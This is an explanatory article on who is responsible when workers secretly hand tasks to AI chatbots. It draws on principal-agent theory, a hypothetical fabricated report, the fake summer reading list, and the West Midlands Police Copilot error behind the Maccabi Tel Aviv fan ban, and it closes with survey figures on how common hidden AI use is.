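# Responsibility when a subordinate uses AI without telling the person in charge

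## The three parties and what changes when AI use is hidden

Hidden AI use occurs when someone doing a task for another person gives some or all of it to an AI system without that person's knowledge. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write fluently on request. It can also produce false claims and fake references that look genuine. Employees, freelancers and professional advisers can all now hand over AI-generated work to people who rely on it. When that work contains an error, the recipient may have passed it on before anyone notices, and a dispute follows about who is responsible.

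The chain has three parties. The principal is the person or body that the task is done for and that relies on the result. The middle agent is the human who receives the task and passes some or all of it to an AI system. The third party is the AI system itself, and the company that supplies it is indirectly involved.

### An example: the report with 40 claims

A manager asks an analyst for a report with 40 factual claims, each with a source. The analyst has a chatbot write it, reads it for style and submits it under his own name. Thirty-eight of the claims are sound, but the chatbot invented the other two and the publications cited for them. The manager finds the report clear and sends it to a client, who makes a decision based on an invented figure and loses money. Nobody meant any harm, and only the analyst knew that a chatbot had written the report.

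The analyst is both the manager's agent and the chatbot's principal. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes the same dual role among investment advisers, where the client delegates to a wealth manager, who delegates to an AI system. The system receives the client's circumstances only through the wealth manager's instructions. The 40-claim report has one more link, because the analyst works for a manager who works for the client, so the client's reason for wanting the figures may never have reached the chatbot.

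Real chains can be just as long. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement with a reading list in which more than half the books did not exist. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer for King Features, a syndicate that sells material to newspapers, had used AI for research and had not checked its output. According to a 404 Media report quoted by Willison (2025), nobody at the *Sun-Times*'s owner reviewed the section, and the owner had not historically reviewed inserts it bought from King Features.

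### Hidden action

Economists call the relation between the manager and the analyst a principal-agent problem. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, reduces it to two people, an agent who chooses among several actions and a principal who is affected by the choice but sees only the result. The principal cannot reliably infer the choice from the result because chance also affects the result. A careful analyst sometimes submits a report with an error in it, and a careless one sometimes submits a clean report. Arrow's standard example is a patient who cannot check whether the physician was as diligent as possible.

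Arrow calls this hidden action. He distinguishes it from hidden information, where the principal may see what the agent does but cannot judge whether it was right, because the agent knows something the principal does not. The manager faces both problems, since she does not see that a chatbot wrote the report and does not know, as the analyst does, that nobody opened the 40 sources.

The theory of hidden action applies to an analyst's choice to use a chatbot without telling his manager. The analyst keeps the hours he saves, while much of the risk of a false claim falls on the manager and the client. Textbook examples usually involve slack effort, and an analyst who uses a chatbot well is not obviously slacking. But Holmström (2018), in a Nobel lecture on the theory, warns against taking the word "effort" literally, since the model fits a wide range of situations.

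The main result on pay, which Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell published separately in 1979, is that the best contract ties payment to every outcome that can carry information about what the agent did (Nobel Prize popular account, 2018). A finished report used to carry some information about what the subordinate did. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) measured how long applicants for online jobs spent reading the job post and writing their proposals. Before language models, the quality of the proposal tracked that effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. One worker's effort also varied from application to application, by about 65% as much as effort varied across the whole sample. This made it possible to compare workers with themselves, in case diligent people simply write better.

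Chatbots weaken this kind of evidence. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and firms that see a mixture they cannot separate. In the model, AI increases effort at the top rather than making it collapse everywhere, but firms can no longer tell from the work how much effort a worker put in.

The classical model assumes that the principal knows what the agent could do but not what the agent did. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows the agent's options. In its model, the agent reveals only some of them and then behaves exactly as an honest agent with only those options would, so the principal never learns that there were others to ask about.

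*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews, and in one of them a software developer gave a similar account. The developer said that people on the team share their AI tools with one another and "completely hide it from management". The developer had finished a piece of exploratory work in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day for themselves. This is one person's story, told to an AI interviewer, but it shows how a manager can be wrong about how long a job takes and have no reason to suspect anyone of idleness.

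### Hidden and unauthorised are different things

Whether AI use is hidden depends on what the principal knows. Whether it is unauthorised depends on the rules and instructions that apply to the task. The two often go together, and people run them together in argument, but all four combinations occur. Here they are for the 40-claim report:

| | The firm's rules allow a chatbot | The firm's rules forbid a chatbot |
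|---|---|---|
| **The manager knows** | The analyst notes on the first page that a chatbot wrote the draft. | The analyst admits it, and the manager, short of time, lets it pass. |
| **The manager does not know** | The analyst uses the firm's own licensed chatbot and does not mention it. | The analyst uses a private account and does not mention it. |

The use of AI for the reading list was hidden and unauthorised. King Features said the freelancer had not disclosed it. In its statement, reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, the company cited a strict policy against creating content with AI that covered staff, cartoonists, columnists and freelance writers.

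Hidden AI use is easier to overlook when the rules allow it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees. One said that everybody there just dumps work into the AI tool and added, "I do too, because they tell me to." An employer that orders its staff to use AI knows in general that they do, but a colleague who opens a particular document still does not know which parts the tool wrote.

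A harder case is a report that the consultancy Deloitte delivered to Australia's employment department. The report contained errors, and Deloitte later issued a corrected version with a new passage in the methodology section. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, that passage disclosed the use of a language model that the department had licensed and hosted on its own systems. The department had therefore approved the tool, at least in the sense that it had paid for it, but the officials who received the first version may not have known that Deloitte had used it for their report.

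Whether AI use was forbidden is a separate question from whether the manager knew about it. An analyst who breaks a ban on AI has committed a disciplinary offence even if all 40 claims are true. If no rule forbids AI but the analyst keeps quiet about using it, the manager is just as uninformed. A manager who knows about forbidden use and lets it pass can no longer claim ignorance.

AI use can also be hidden from some people and known to others. A technical writer interviewed by Van Nuenen and colleagues had clients who all wanted AI used in the work, as long as detection software could not find it. These clients knew about the AI use, but anyone who later relied on the text as human writing did not.

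### Where tool use ends and delegation begins

Nobody expects the analyst to report that he ran a spell-checker. Unreported AI use counts as hidden only if it matters to the task, so any account of hidden use has to distinguish using a tool from handing over the work.

Van Nuenen and colleagues use the sociologist Erving Goffman's division of the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author composes them, and the principal (not the economists' principal) is the one whose position they express. A press secretary animates words that speechwriters composed on behalf of an office, and the podium and seal make that arrangement visible. When the analyst uses a spell-checker, he still fills all three roles. When a chatbot composes the claims, he is no longer their author, but the report still carries his name and nothing in it shows the change.

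For practical purposes, an AI system is doing part of the task, rather than serving as a tool, when it supplies something the principal was relying on the middle agent to supply. In the example, that means finding sources, judging whether they support a claim, and stating the claim correctly, but not spelling. A chatbot that shortens a paragraph the analyst wrote is normally a tool, although if it changes "may rise" to "will rise", it has altered a claim. A chatbot that summarises a source the analyst has never opened is doing part of the task even if he types every word himself, so the share of machine-written words is a poor measure. The distinction also depends on the task, since a spell-checker does the whole job in a spelling test.

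Choudhuri and colleagues report that about a fifth of the Microsoft employees who answered a question on good and bad practice applied a different standard. They said that the sender must understand the work well enough to explain it and answer for it. That is sensible, but it tests whether someone supervised the delegation. An analyst who checks all 40 sources after the chatbot has finished would pass, even though he delegated the drafting.

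### What the principal loses

The manager first loses the chance to decide what to do about the AI use. If she had known, she could have refused a chatbot's report, accepted it on condition that someone check every source, paid less for it, or used the chatbot herself. King Features had already made its choice, and the freelancer overrode it by staying silent. One interviewee in *The Fabricated Front*, the owner of a small handyman business, realized that a graphic designer was apparently just pasting the owner's instructions into an AI system. The owner started writing them as prompts for the AI and remarked that one really ought to skip the middleman. If the owner hadn't noticed, they would have kept paying for a designer's judgment that they apparently weren't getting.

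She also doesn't know which errors to look for. A reviewer who believes a person wrote a report expects a person's mistakes, such as a misread table or an out-of-date figure, and looks hardest where the writing is weak. But an AI's invented source can appear in a well-written passage. People who know they are using a chatbot adapt their checks. A scientist told the interviewer that about half the time the AI gives quotations that do not exist, and so checks every reference. The technical writer makes the AI produce the opening sentence of the body of each work it cites. The manager has no reason to make such checks. One Microsoft employee complained that polished drafts have a confident tone that hides that nobody has checked the specifics, and that they shift the work of catching errors to the reader "without the warning that it's needed".

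Telling the manager would not have made the two claims true, and recipients seem to know this. In the same survey, 63.6% of those who answered said the sender should read and verify the work first, while only 11.9% asked the sender to disclose that AI was used and how much. Another 5.0% rejected special disclosure, some of them because AI use has become too ordinary to mention. That reason holds where every reader already assumes AI was used, but the assumption does not help anyone find the two false claims among 40. To find them, the manager needs to know what the analyst checked, which 4.8% asked for. All the respondents work at one technology company where AI is routine, and readers elsewhere may expect less AI use and want more warning.

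The last loss appears only after something has gone wrong, when the manager has to find out how the two claims got in and whether there are others like them. An analyst who did the research himself could go back to his notes, but one who delegated it to an AI may have no transcript and never had his own reasons for including a claim. Van Nuenen and colleagues call this provenance opacity, where work looks defensible until somebody asks for the reasoning behind it and the worker cannot reconstruct it.

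In the Deloitte case, outsiders had to guess whether AI had caused the report's errors. Chris Rudge, the academic who criticised the report, had only a "strong hypothesis" that it had until the corrected version disclosed the use of a language model. Even then, according to another story in the AI Incident Database, Deloitte stood by its findings and did not say that AI had caused the errors, so Rudge still had to infer the cause from the disclosure and the kind of errors.

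### Four senses of "responsible"

When the client asks who is responsible for the loss, there are several answers because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, in which the word covers the captain's duties, his part in causing the loss of the ship, his fitness for command and his liability. *Hart on Responsibility* lists these four varieties, and other philosophers have since drawn up longer and shorter lists. Disputes over hidden AI use are mostly about who has to explain, who has to pay, who deserves blame and who has a duty to put things right.

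*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) defines two of these. Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, and public officials owe a version of it to the public. Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and depends on intention, knowledge or control. Legal liability can require people to pay even if they did nothing wrong. The duty to put things right covers withdrawing the report, warning anyone who has relied on it and repairing the damage. This duty can also fall on someone who was not at fault. *Moral Entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) treats accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them as separate ways of taking responsibility for what someone else did.

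In the example, the four can fall to four different parties. The manager has to explain, because she sent the report and the client will call her, but she is the only person in the firm's part of the chain who cannot say where the figures came from. The firm may have to pay, depending on liability rules, which vary with the relationship. The analyst deserves most of the blame, because he put his name to the report knowing that nobody had checked the sources. Putting things right includes checking the other 38 claims, and the firm could reasonably give that job to a colleague who did not work on the report.

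The chatbot is a cause of the loss. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) count anything as causally responsible if it was *a* cause, not necessarily the main one, so the chatbot's part does not cancel the analyst's. They hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties. It can have no legal duties or liability because no legal system treats it as a legal person, nor can it have moral duties or be morally blamed, because in their view it cannot choose not to act as it does. The company that supplies the chatbot can have duties and be liable, because it is an institution.

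Responsibility for the reading list was divided in much the same way. Buscaglia took the blame, calling himself "completely at fault", and King Features dismissed him. The *Sun-Times*, whose newsroom had not produced the section, had to explain it to readers, and its chief executive said that subscribers would not be charged for that day's edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. She also accepted that the paper was at fault for not making clear to readers that the section came from outside. Bauder notes that it was not clear who at King Features should have edited the list.

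## How hidden AI errors pass upward

A false claim from an AI system usually passes through several people before it does harm, and each has a chance to stop it. The fullest official record of such a case concerns West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, England. In September 2025, a staff member used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the United Kingdom. Copilot gave a match that never took place. Seven weeks later, the force included the match in a report to the body advising on whether Maccabi's fans could attend a game in Birmingham. The chief constable then told Parliament twice that his force had not used AI.

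The game was a Europa League match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the safety certificate and took advice from a Safety Advisory Group, where the police and other local bodies meet. Within the police, a gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander turned it into a tactical plan, and bronze commanders ran parts of the operation. The staff member was the middle agent and the commanders were the principals. The commanders were also agents, because the advisory group relied on what they told it.

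### From a search result to a police report

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, eventually gave the dates in a letter to MPs (Guildford, 2026). He wrote that the force's Intelligence Manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the result to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted it in the tactical plan, and the Intelligence Manager briefed it to the first gold meeting on 17 September. The result then went into the document dated 23 October, which the force presented to the advisory group the next day.

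The Intelligence Manager knew where the answer had come from. Guildford did not say whether the email mentioned Copilot, so it is unclear whether the silver commander knew too. Both could have checked the answer against a national database in which football officers file reports on past matches. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford said that an officer had looked there, found nothing on Maccabi, and turned to Google. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed that the database held nothing on the club. He said Maccabi had played in the country, but nobody had recorded any incidents. The empty result was useful because it suggested that earlier visits had passed without notable trouble, but the officer treated it as missing information.

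A phone call would have exposed the error. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December 2025 that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the date in question, according to UK Parliament's transcript. He pointed out that a real match in London would have left a report with the Metropolitan Police. Maccabi had actually visited Chelsea and, before that, Stoke, but the force had not asked the Metropolitan Police or Staffordshire Police about those visits.

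Guildford said he had not called the Metropolitan Police about West Ham because the item was irrelevant. This helps explain how a false detail can get past several readers. No decision depended on the date of an old match, so readers had little reason to look it up. But the detail still did some damage, because it took the place of two real matches from which the force could have learned how Maccabi's fans behave in English cities.

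The force also had a procedure for testing what it collected. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, its head of football policing, told the Home Affairs Committee that information is anything available, while intelligence is information that someone has assessed and made fit to act on. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara added that officers look for corroboration and give each item a handling code. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), by the head of the police inspectorate, found that some of the material in the October report had never gone through this process. The intelligence bronze commander, whose job was to collate such material, did not help prepare the report. The advisory group could not tell which items had not been tested.

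### What the AI errors caused

The dates rule out the invented West Ham match as a cause of the first decision to ban the away fans. On 7 October the silver commander briefed the advisory group orally, and Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in that briefing. Two days later the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false statements about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. On 16 October the group heard another oral briefing, which did not repeat those statements, and decided to exclude the away fans. The written report that included the West Ham match reached the group on 24 October, eight days after that decision.

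The match was not the only AI error, however. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. Some of these were already in the letter of 10 October, so AI-derived claims reached the group's chair before the ban. The IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, has since said that the briefing presented on 24 October "underpinned" the decision. The four official accounts differ both on what came from AI and on how it bore on the ban:

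| Account | What came from AI | Bearing on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke, 14 January 2026 | The West Ham match, according to one interviewee | The group decided on 16 October, but the inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation |
| Guildford, 15 January 2026 | The West Ham match | The match entered police planning in September; he had told MPs in December that it had no material impact on the report |
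| Home Affairs Committee, February 2026 | The West Ham match and some key claims about Amsterdam | Police input was the main driver of the decision, and the letter of 10 October already contained some AI-derived claims |
| IOPC, August 2026 | Inaccurate information from AI searches, as an allegation against a staff member | The briefing of 24 October underpinned the decision |

The watchdog's wording fits the dates if "the decision" includes keeping the ban in place, though the watchdog has not explicitly said so. After the government pressed for other options, the group met again on 24 October, and its chair called the meeting "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". A report that arrived that day came too late to have caused the ban's adoption, but it could have supported keeping it.

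The Amsterdam claims had more opportunity to influence the first decision, but their effect is hard to measure because the MPs did not publish a list of which ones came from Copilot. One of these claims, in the October report, was that Maccabi fans had thrown people into the river. Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently put there by a pro-Palestinian group, so the report had blamed the victim's side. Guildford told MPs in December that the claim came from a video call between a West Midlands chief inspector and three Dutch commanders on 1 October. The Home Affairs Committee listed the river claim among the questionable contents of the letter, some of which came from an AI search. Nobody recorded the call, and the chief inspector threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so it may be impossible to find out whether the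 error began with a person or a program.

Until the call, the force had planned to host the away fans, and Roberts described the Dutch commanders' account as the "tipping point". O'Hara used the same chronology to defend the force. He argued that the West Ham error entered the operation when officers still expected Maccabi fans to come, so nobody had gone looking for it to justify a ban. That argument is sound for the West Ham match, but not for claims about Amsterdam that appeared after the force had changed its mind.

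Cooke blamed much of the failure on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Seven of the eight inaccuracies he listed in the October report concerned Amsterdam, and he concluded that the force had overstated both the disorder there and the fans' part in it. The force had spoken to Dutch police but apparently not to police in other places where Maccabi had played more recently. It also consulted representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community too late to affect its recommendation, and so missed people who might have disagreed. The Home Affairs Committee added that the force had played down threats to the visiting fans from people in Birmingham. It seems more likely that AI supplied material for a conclusion the commanders were already reaching than that it led them to it. The bias would also have made them less likely to question false claims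 that fitted that conclusion.

The advisory group was the last check before the council. Its chair asked for a clearer rationale and, before the meeting of 24 October, for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group might place on it. The force that had made the recommendation answered both requests with longer documents that contained more false claims. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the group would not have wanted to second-guess the police, but noted that what happened in Amsterdam was a matter of public record. Members could have compared the police account with the official Dutch reports. Cooke thought the force had argued so strongly that members had little or no option but to accept its recommendation.

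### The two denials and the correction

Once outsiders asked where the claims had come from, their questions had to go back down the same chain. The policing minister was among the first to ask. *Policing Minister to CC Craig Guildford* (Jones, 2025), written on 10 December 2025, refers to an earlier request to clarify the origin of the force's intelligence, which Guildford had answered on 28 November.

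Guildford had the document reviewed before the hearing on 1 December, where he admitted that the claim about the West Ham match was wrong and blamed "social media scraping". When the MP Paul Kohler asked if someone had done an AI search and put the result straight into the report, he replied, "No, not at all". Kohler's explanation was right, and Guildford could have asked to see the search behind the claim.

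On 6 January 2026 Guildford gave the Home Affairs Committee a different explanation. He said an officer had "basically googled" the last fixture, and "We do not use AI". The chair, Dame Karen Bradley, asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara also told the committee that AI had not been used.

There had been two searches. Guildford wrote in a letter of 15 January that the dedicated football officer had searched Google and the Intelligence Manager had used Copilot. A true account of the Google search could have hidden the use of Copilot. Guildford had told the inspectorate that the force used no AI tools to prepare the report, but another interviewee told Cooke that the error came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for false information that an AI system presents as fact.

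The general statement that the force did not use AI was also wrong. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, found minutes of an ethics panel that had questioned the force about Copilot on 17 September 2025, the same day the Intelligence Manager briefed the false match to the gold meeting. An assistant chief constable told the panel that the force already had a policy on who could use Copilot and for what. Office-based support staff would get it and frontline officers would not, because of the cost. So the organisation knew it had Copilot, even if its chief constable did not know someone had used it for this operation.

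Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on Friday 9 January. He sent the committee a correction on 12 January, apologising and saying he had honestly believed what he told it. UK Parliament's *Football Policing* (2025), a running list of the committee's documents, lists the correction as published on 14 January. Cooke's findings went to the Home Secretary the same day. Guildford retired on 16 January, and three days later his temporary replacement, Scott Green, apologised for the force's failings, as Morris (2026) reported. Green also suspended the use of Copilot across the force, according to The JC.

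The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had at first disclosed it to him or O'Hara. But the committee also understood that people within the force had disclosed the AI use by 6 January, when Guildford gave his second denial. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since he had five weeks after the first hearing to find out. The case shows that the person at the top can remain unaware of hidden AI use after others have found out about it, though whether such a failure breaches a legal duty to supervise is a separate question.

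Unlike the public apology, which concerned the force as a whole, the disciplinary case concerns individuals. On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it had served conduct notices on Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It saw an indication that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member might have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford and the senior officer who led the work on the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The notices mean that the IOPC is investigating, but disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow.

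No outcome of that investigation was public by early December 2026. The inspectorate did complete its wider inquiry. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inquiry recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence. It also called for new guidance for members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a human verify the output.

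### How a claim gains authority and loses its source

The claim about the West Ham match came from Copilot, a program that sometimes makes things up. When the Intelligence Manager emailed it to the silver commander, it became a colleague's finding. The tactical plan then included it as background to a police operation, and the October report presented it as a statement by the police force. The claim carried more authority at each step, although nobody had added any evidence for it. The advisory group read a named opponent, a competition and an exact date, the same details that a report of a real match would have given.

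Some context was also lost at each step. The Intelligence Manager had the question, the answer, and any links or warnings that Copilot displayed with it. A commander reading a summary had less, and the advisory group had only the sentence. Summaries normally leave things out, and in most offices a reader can make up for this by assuming that the writer looked at a proper source, but that assumption is unsafe when AI use is hidden.

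People then judge the claim by the person who passed it on. When MPs asked Guildford if the Amsterdam account was true, he answered several times that he had no reason to doubt his chief inspector's integrity. Kohler objected that he was asking what had happened, not what someone had been told. An honest officer can unknowingly pass on a false statement, so vouching for the officer doesn't show that the statement is true.

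Figures also lose their sources when no AI is involved. The October report put the number of officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000. Guildford called this the silver commander's professional assumption about the whole event. The Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only as the number they understood Paris had used for an Israeli national team fixture. Under either explanation, the report presented an estimate or another city's figure as a fact about Amsterdam. The MPs and inspectors could investigate the figure because they could question the people involved. Copilot has no memory of events that an inspector could compare with a police officer's account, and it may answer the same query differently the next time.

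Adding more people to the chain does not necessarily help. Suppose five people handle a false claim in turn, and each has a 30% chance of catching it when they think nobody else has checked. The claim gets past all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If each assumes that someone earlier has checked, and their chance of catching it falls to 5%, it gets through about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). These percentages are invented, but the effect is general. A manager who receives the 40-claim report after three colleagues have read it may trust it more than one that came straight from the analyst, even though all three may have trusted the analyst without checking.

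Some subordinates may not realise that they have used AI. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* points out that ordinary Google searches now return AI-written overviews, and that Microsoft has built Copilot into its Edge browser. Someone who reads one of these overviews could honestly report having done a Google search, so Bradley's question about the AI function on Google was a good one. Asking which web page showed the fixture would have been more reliable, because no genuine record of it could exist, whatever tool the officer had used.

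### When the delegated job is checking

A principal who doubts a claim can ask a second person to check it. The manager in the earlier example might give the 40-claim report to another analyst, who could paste it into a chatbot, ask whether it looks sound, and return it with approval. The report would then have two analysts' names on it, though neither had opened a source. Hidden AI use is especially damaging here because the second analyst's job was to provide an independent judgment.

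The best evidence on how hidden AI errors pass upward comes from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They answer surveys, write short texts and label data, for example by marking which comments are abusive. Researchers buy their work as a sample of human opinion, and AI developers use human labels to train and test their systems.

For their 2023 study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise extracts from medical research papers. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and chatbots are especially convenient for summarising. A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language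 Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of workers given no instructions about AI had used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making copying and pasting harder cut the rate by about half.

In a newer study, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants recruited from an online research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This is similar to the earlier estimates, but those relied on detection and this one on self-reports, so the similarity does not show that use has stayed level. Some users presumably did not admit to it. All of these figures also predate the models available in late 2026, and they concern written answers. Hidden use may be harder to notice in labelling, which usually means choosing an option and so leaves no prose to examine.

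Buyers of labels usually guard against mistakes by having several workers label each item and taking the majority answer. Suppose three workers each label an item yes or no, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Now suppose each worker has a one-in-three chance of secretly passing the item to the same model, which is also wrong 10% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. In 7 cases out of 27, at least two workers use the model, so its answer becomes the majority answer and is wrong 10% of the time. The overall error rate rises to about 4.7%, even though each worker's labels are as accurate as before.

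The change is larger for mistakes on which all three agree, which rise from 1 item in 1,000 to 1 in 150. A buyer who sends only disputed items for review would never see these mistakes, and would probably take the agreement as a sign of quality.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of workers using different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

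A buyer who wants correct labels and does not care who makes them may get better ones when workers secretly use AI, but could have used the model openly at much lower cost and kept the human workers for items on which an independent view was worth paying for. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average in the labelling tasks it tested. The follow-up study by Veselovsky and colleagues also suggests that AI use can improve the work, since summaries by workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

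The argument fails altogether when the purpose is to test AI. If a developer compares a model's answers with human labels, and the workers took their labels from that model or a similar one, the model will get credit for its own mistakes. Surveys of human opinion have the same problem, because a chatbot's answer, however polished, is not the participant's opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written answers were more uniform and more positive than human ones, so they could make a divided population look more united than it is. AI use raises similar doubts when scientists review one another's papers.

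Whether a check of a factual claim is independent depends mostly on the evidence the checker consults. A second police officer who asked another chatbot about West Ham might have received the same false answer, or a different one with no better basis. Looking up West Ham's past results would have shown that the club played Olympiacos on 9 November 2023.

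## How common hidden AI use is, and what admitting it costs

Surveys give very different figures for how many workers hide their AI use, mainly because their questions differ. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 57% of workers had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own. The software company WalkMe asked American workers whether they had passed off AI-generated work as their own, and the share who said yes fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year (*The AI Confidence Trap*, 2026). Deloitte found that almost one in ten British workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

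| Sponsor | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Workers in 47 countries | Avoiding revealing AI use, or presenting AI content as their own, at least rarely | 57% |
| WalkMe | 2,037 US adults who use AI at work | Passing off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| Deloitte UK | 25,000 UK workers | Using generative AI without the employer's knowledge | 31% |
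| Deloitte UK | The same 25,000 | Using an AI tool the employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |

### What the figures count

Of the 48,340 people in the KPMG survey, only those with jobs answered the questions about work. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page puts their number at more than 32,000. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped pay for the research, and the university team ran it independently.

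The questions began "At your work, how often have you…", and the answers ranged from never to very often. The 57% combines two of these questions. According to an article by the researchers on Startup Daily, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. The 57% looks like an average of the two. It cannot be the share of workers who had done one or the other, because that would have to be at least 61%.

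The 57% figure also includes people who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% had avoided revealing their AI use and 39% had presented AI content as their own, which is much closer to WalkMe's result. Gillespie and colleagues describe some of the answers in this group as coming from employees who use AI. If only those employees answered the questions on secrecy, 57% of them would be about 42% of all employees, since 27% never intentionally use AI at work.

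WalkMe sells software that guides employees through other software, so it benefits when employers worry about how their staff use AI. According to WalkMe, its 2025 figure came from a polling firm's survey of 1,000 American workers who used AI in their jobs, conducted in July of that year. If both polls had used random samples, chance could explain a difference of about four percentage points, but the fall was 16 points. However, the two polls may have reached different kinds of workers. Someone who took up AI in 2026 because the whole office had done so would not have qualified for the earlier poll, and may have had less reason to hide it.

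WalkMe's explanation is that workers "are becoming more comfortable" with AI. Lichtenberg (2026) put it more bluntly in *Workers are lying less about AI*, writing that the lying had become unnecessary because nobody needs to fake a competence they believe they have. That would explain why the share of workers who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting also fell in the same survey. It explains the fall in passing off AI work poorly, because someone who is good with a chatbot can still put their own name on its draft. These workers may have become more open, or they may have stopped thinking of AI-assisted work as anyone's but their own, and a yes-or-no question about "passing off" cannot distinguish the two.

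Deloitte's survey is the most useful of the three because it measured hidden and unauthorised use separately. It ran from 7 May to 10 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 63% of the workers had used generative AI for work and 31% were using it without their employer's knowledge. News reports differ on whether the 31% refers to all workers or only to AI users. The headline of TechRadar's *Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up* puts it at nearly a third of AI users, which would be just under 20% of all workers. On either reading, hidden use was two or three times as common as use of a tool that the employer had banned or would dislike.

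### Why the answers cannot settle the matter

Estimates of unauthorised use vary even more. Deloitte's *TrustID Workforce AI Report Q3 2025* (2025) found that 43% of workers who had generative AI available at work broke their employer's policy by using unapproved tools. The same firm's British survey found almost 10%. A tool can be unapproved simply because nobody has reviewed it, so the first survey's question counts many people whom the British one would miss. But differences in wording do not explain all the variation. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office professionals said they had done work with AI tools they thought were not permitted, according to TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI*. That figure is almost seven times Deloitte's British result, although the two surveys asked similar questions. Microsoft has published a figure of 71% for unauthorised use,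 Claims Journal reports.

Workers also have a reason to understate their AI use. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but still warn that it may under-report misuse, because people prefer answers that make them look good. In their survey, 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. This doesn't prove that the first figure is too low, because several people can know about the same person's misuse. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a poll of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI models. In that poll, 46% said they would not reveal that AI had played a role in work under their own name, but 54% thought that other people should.

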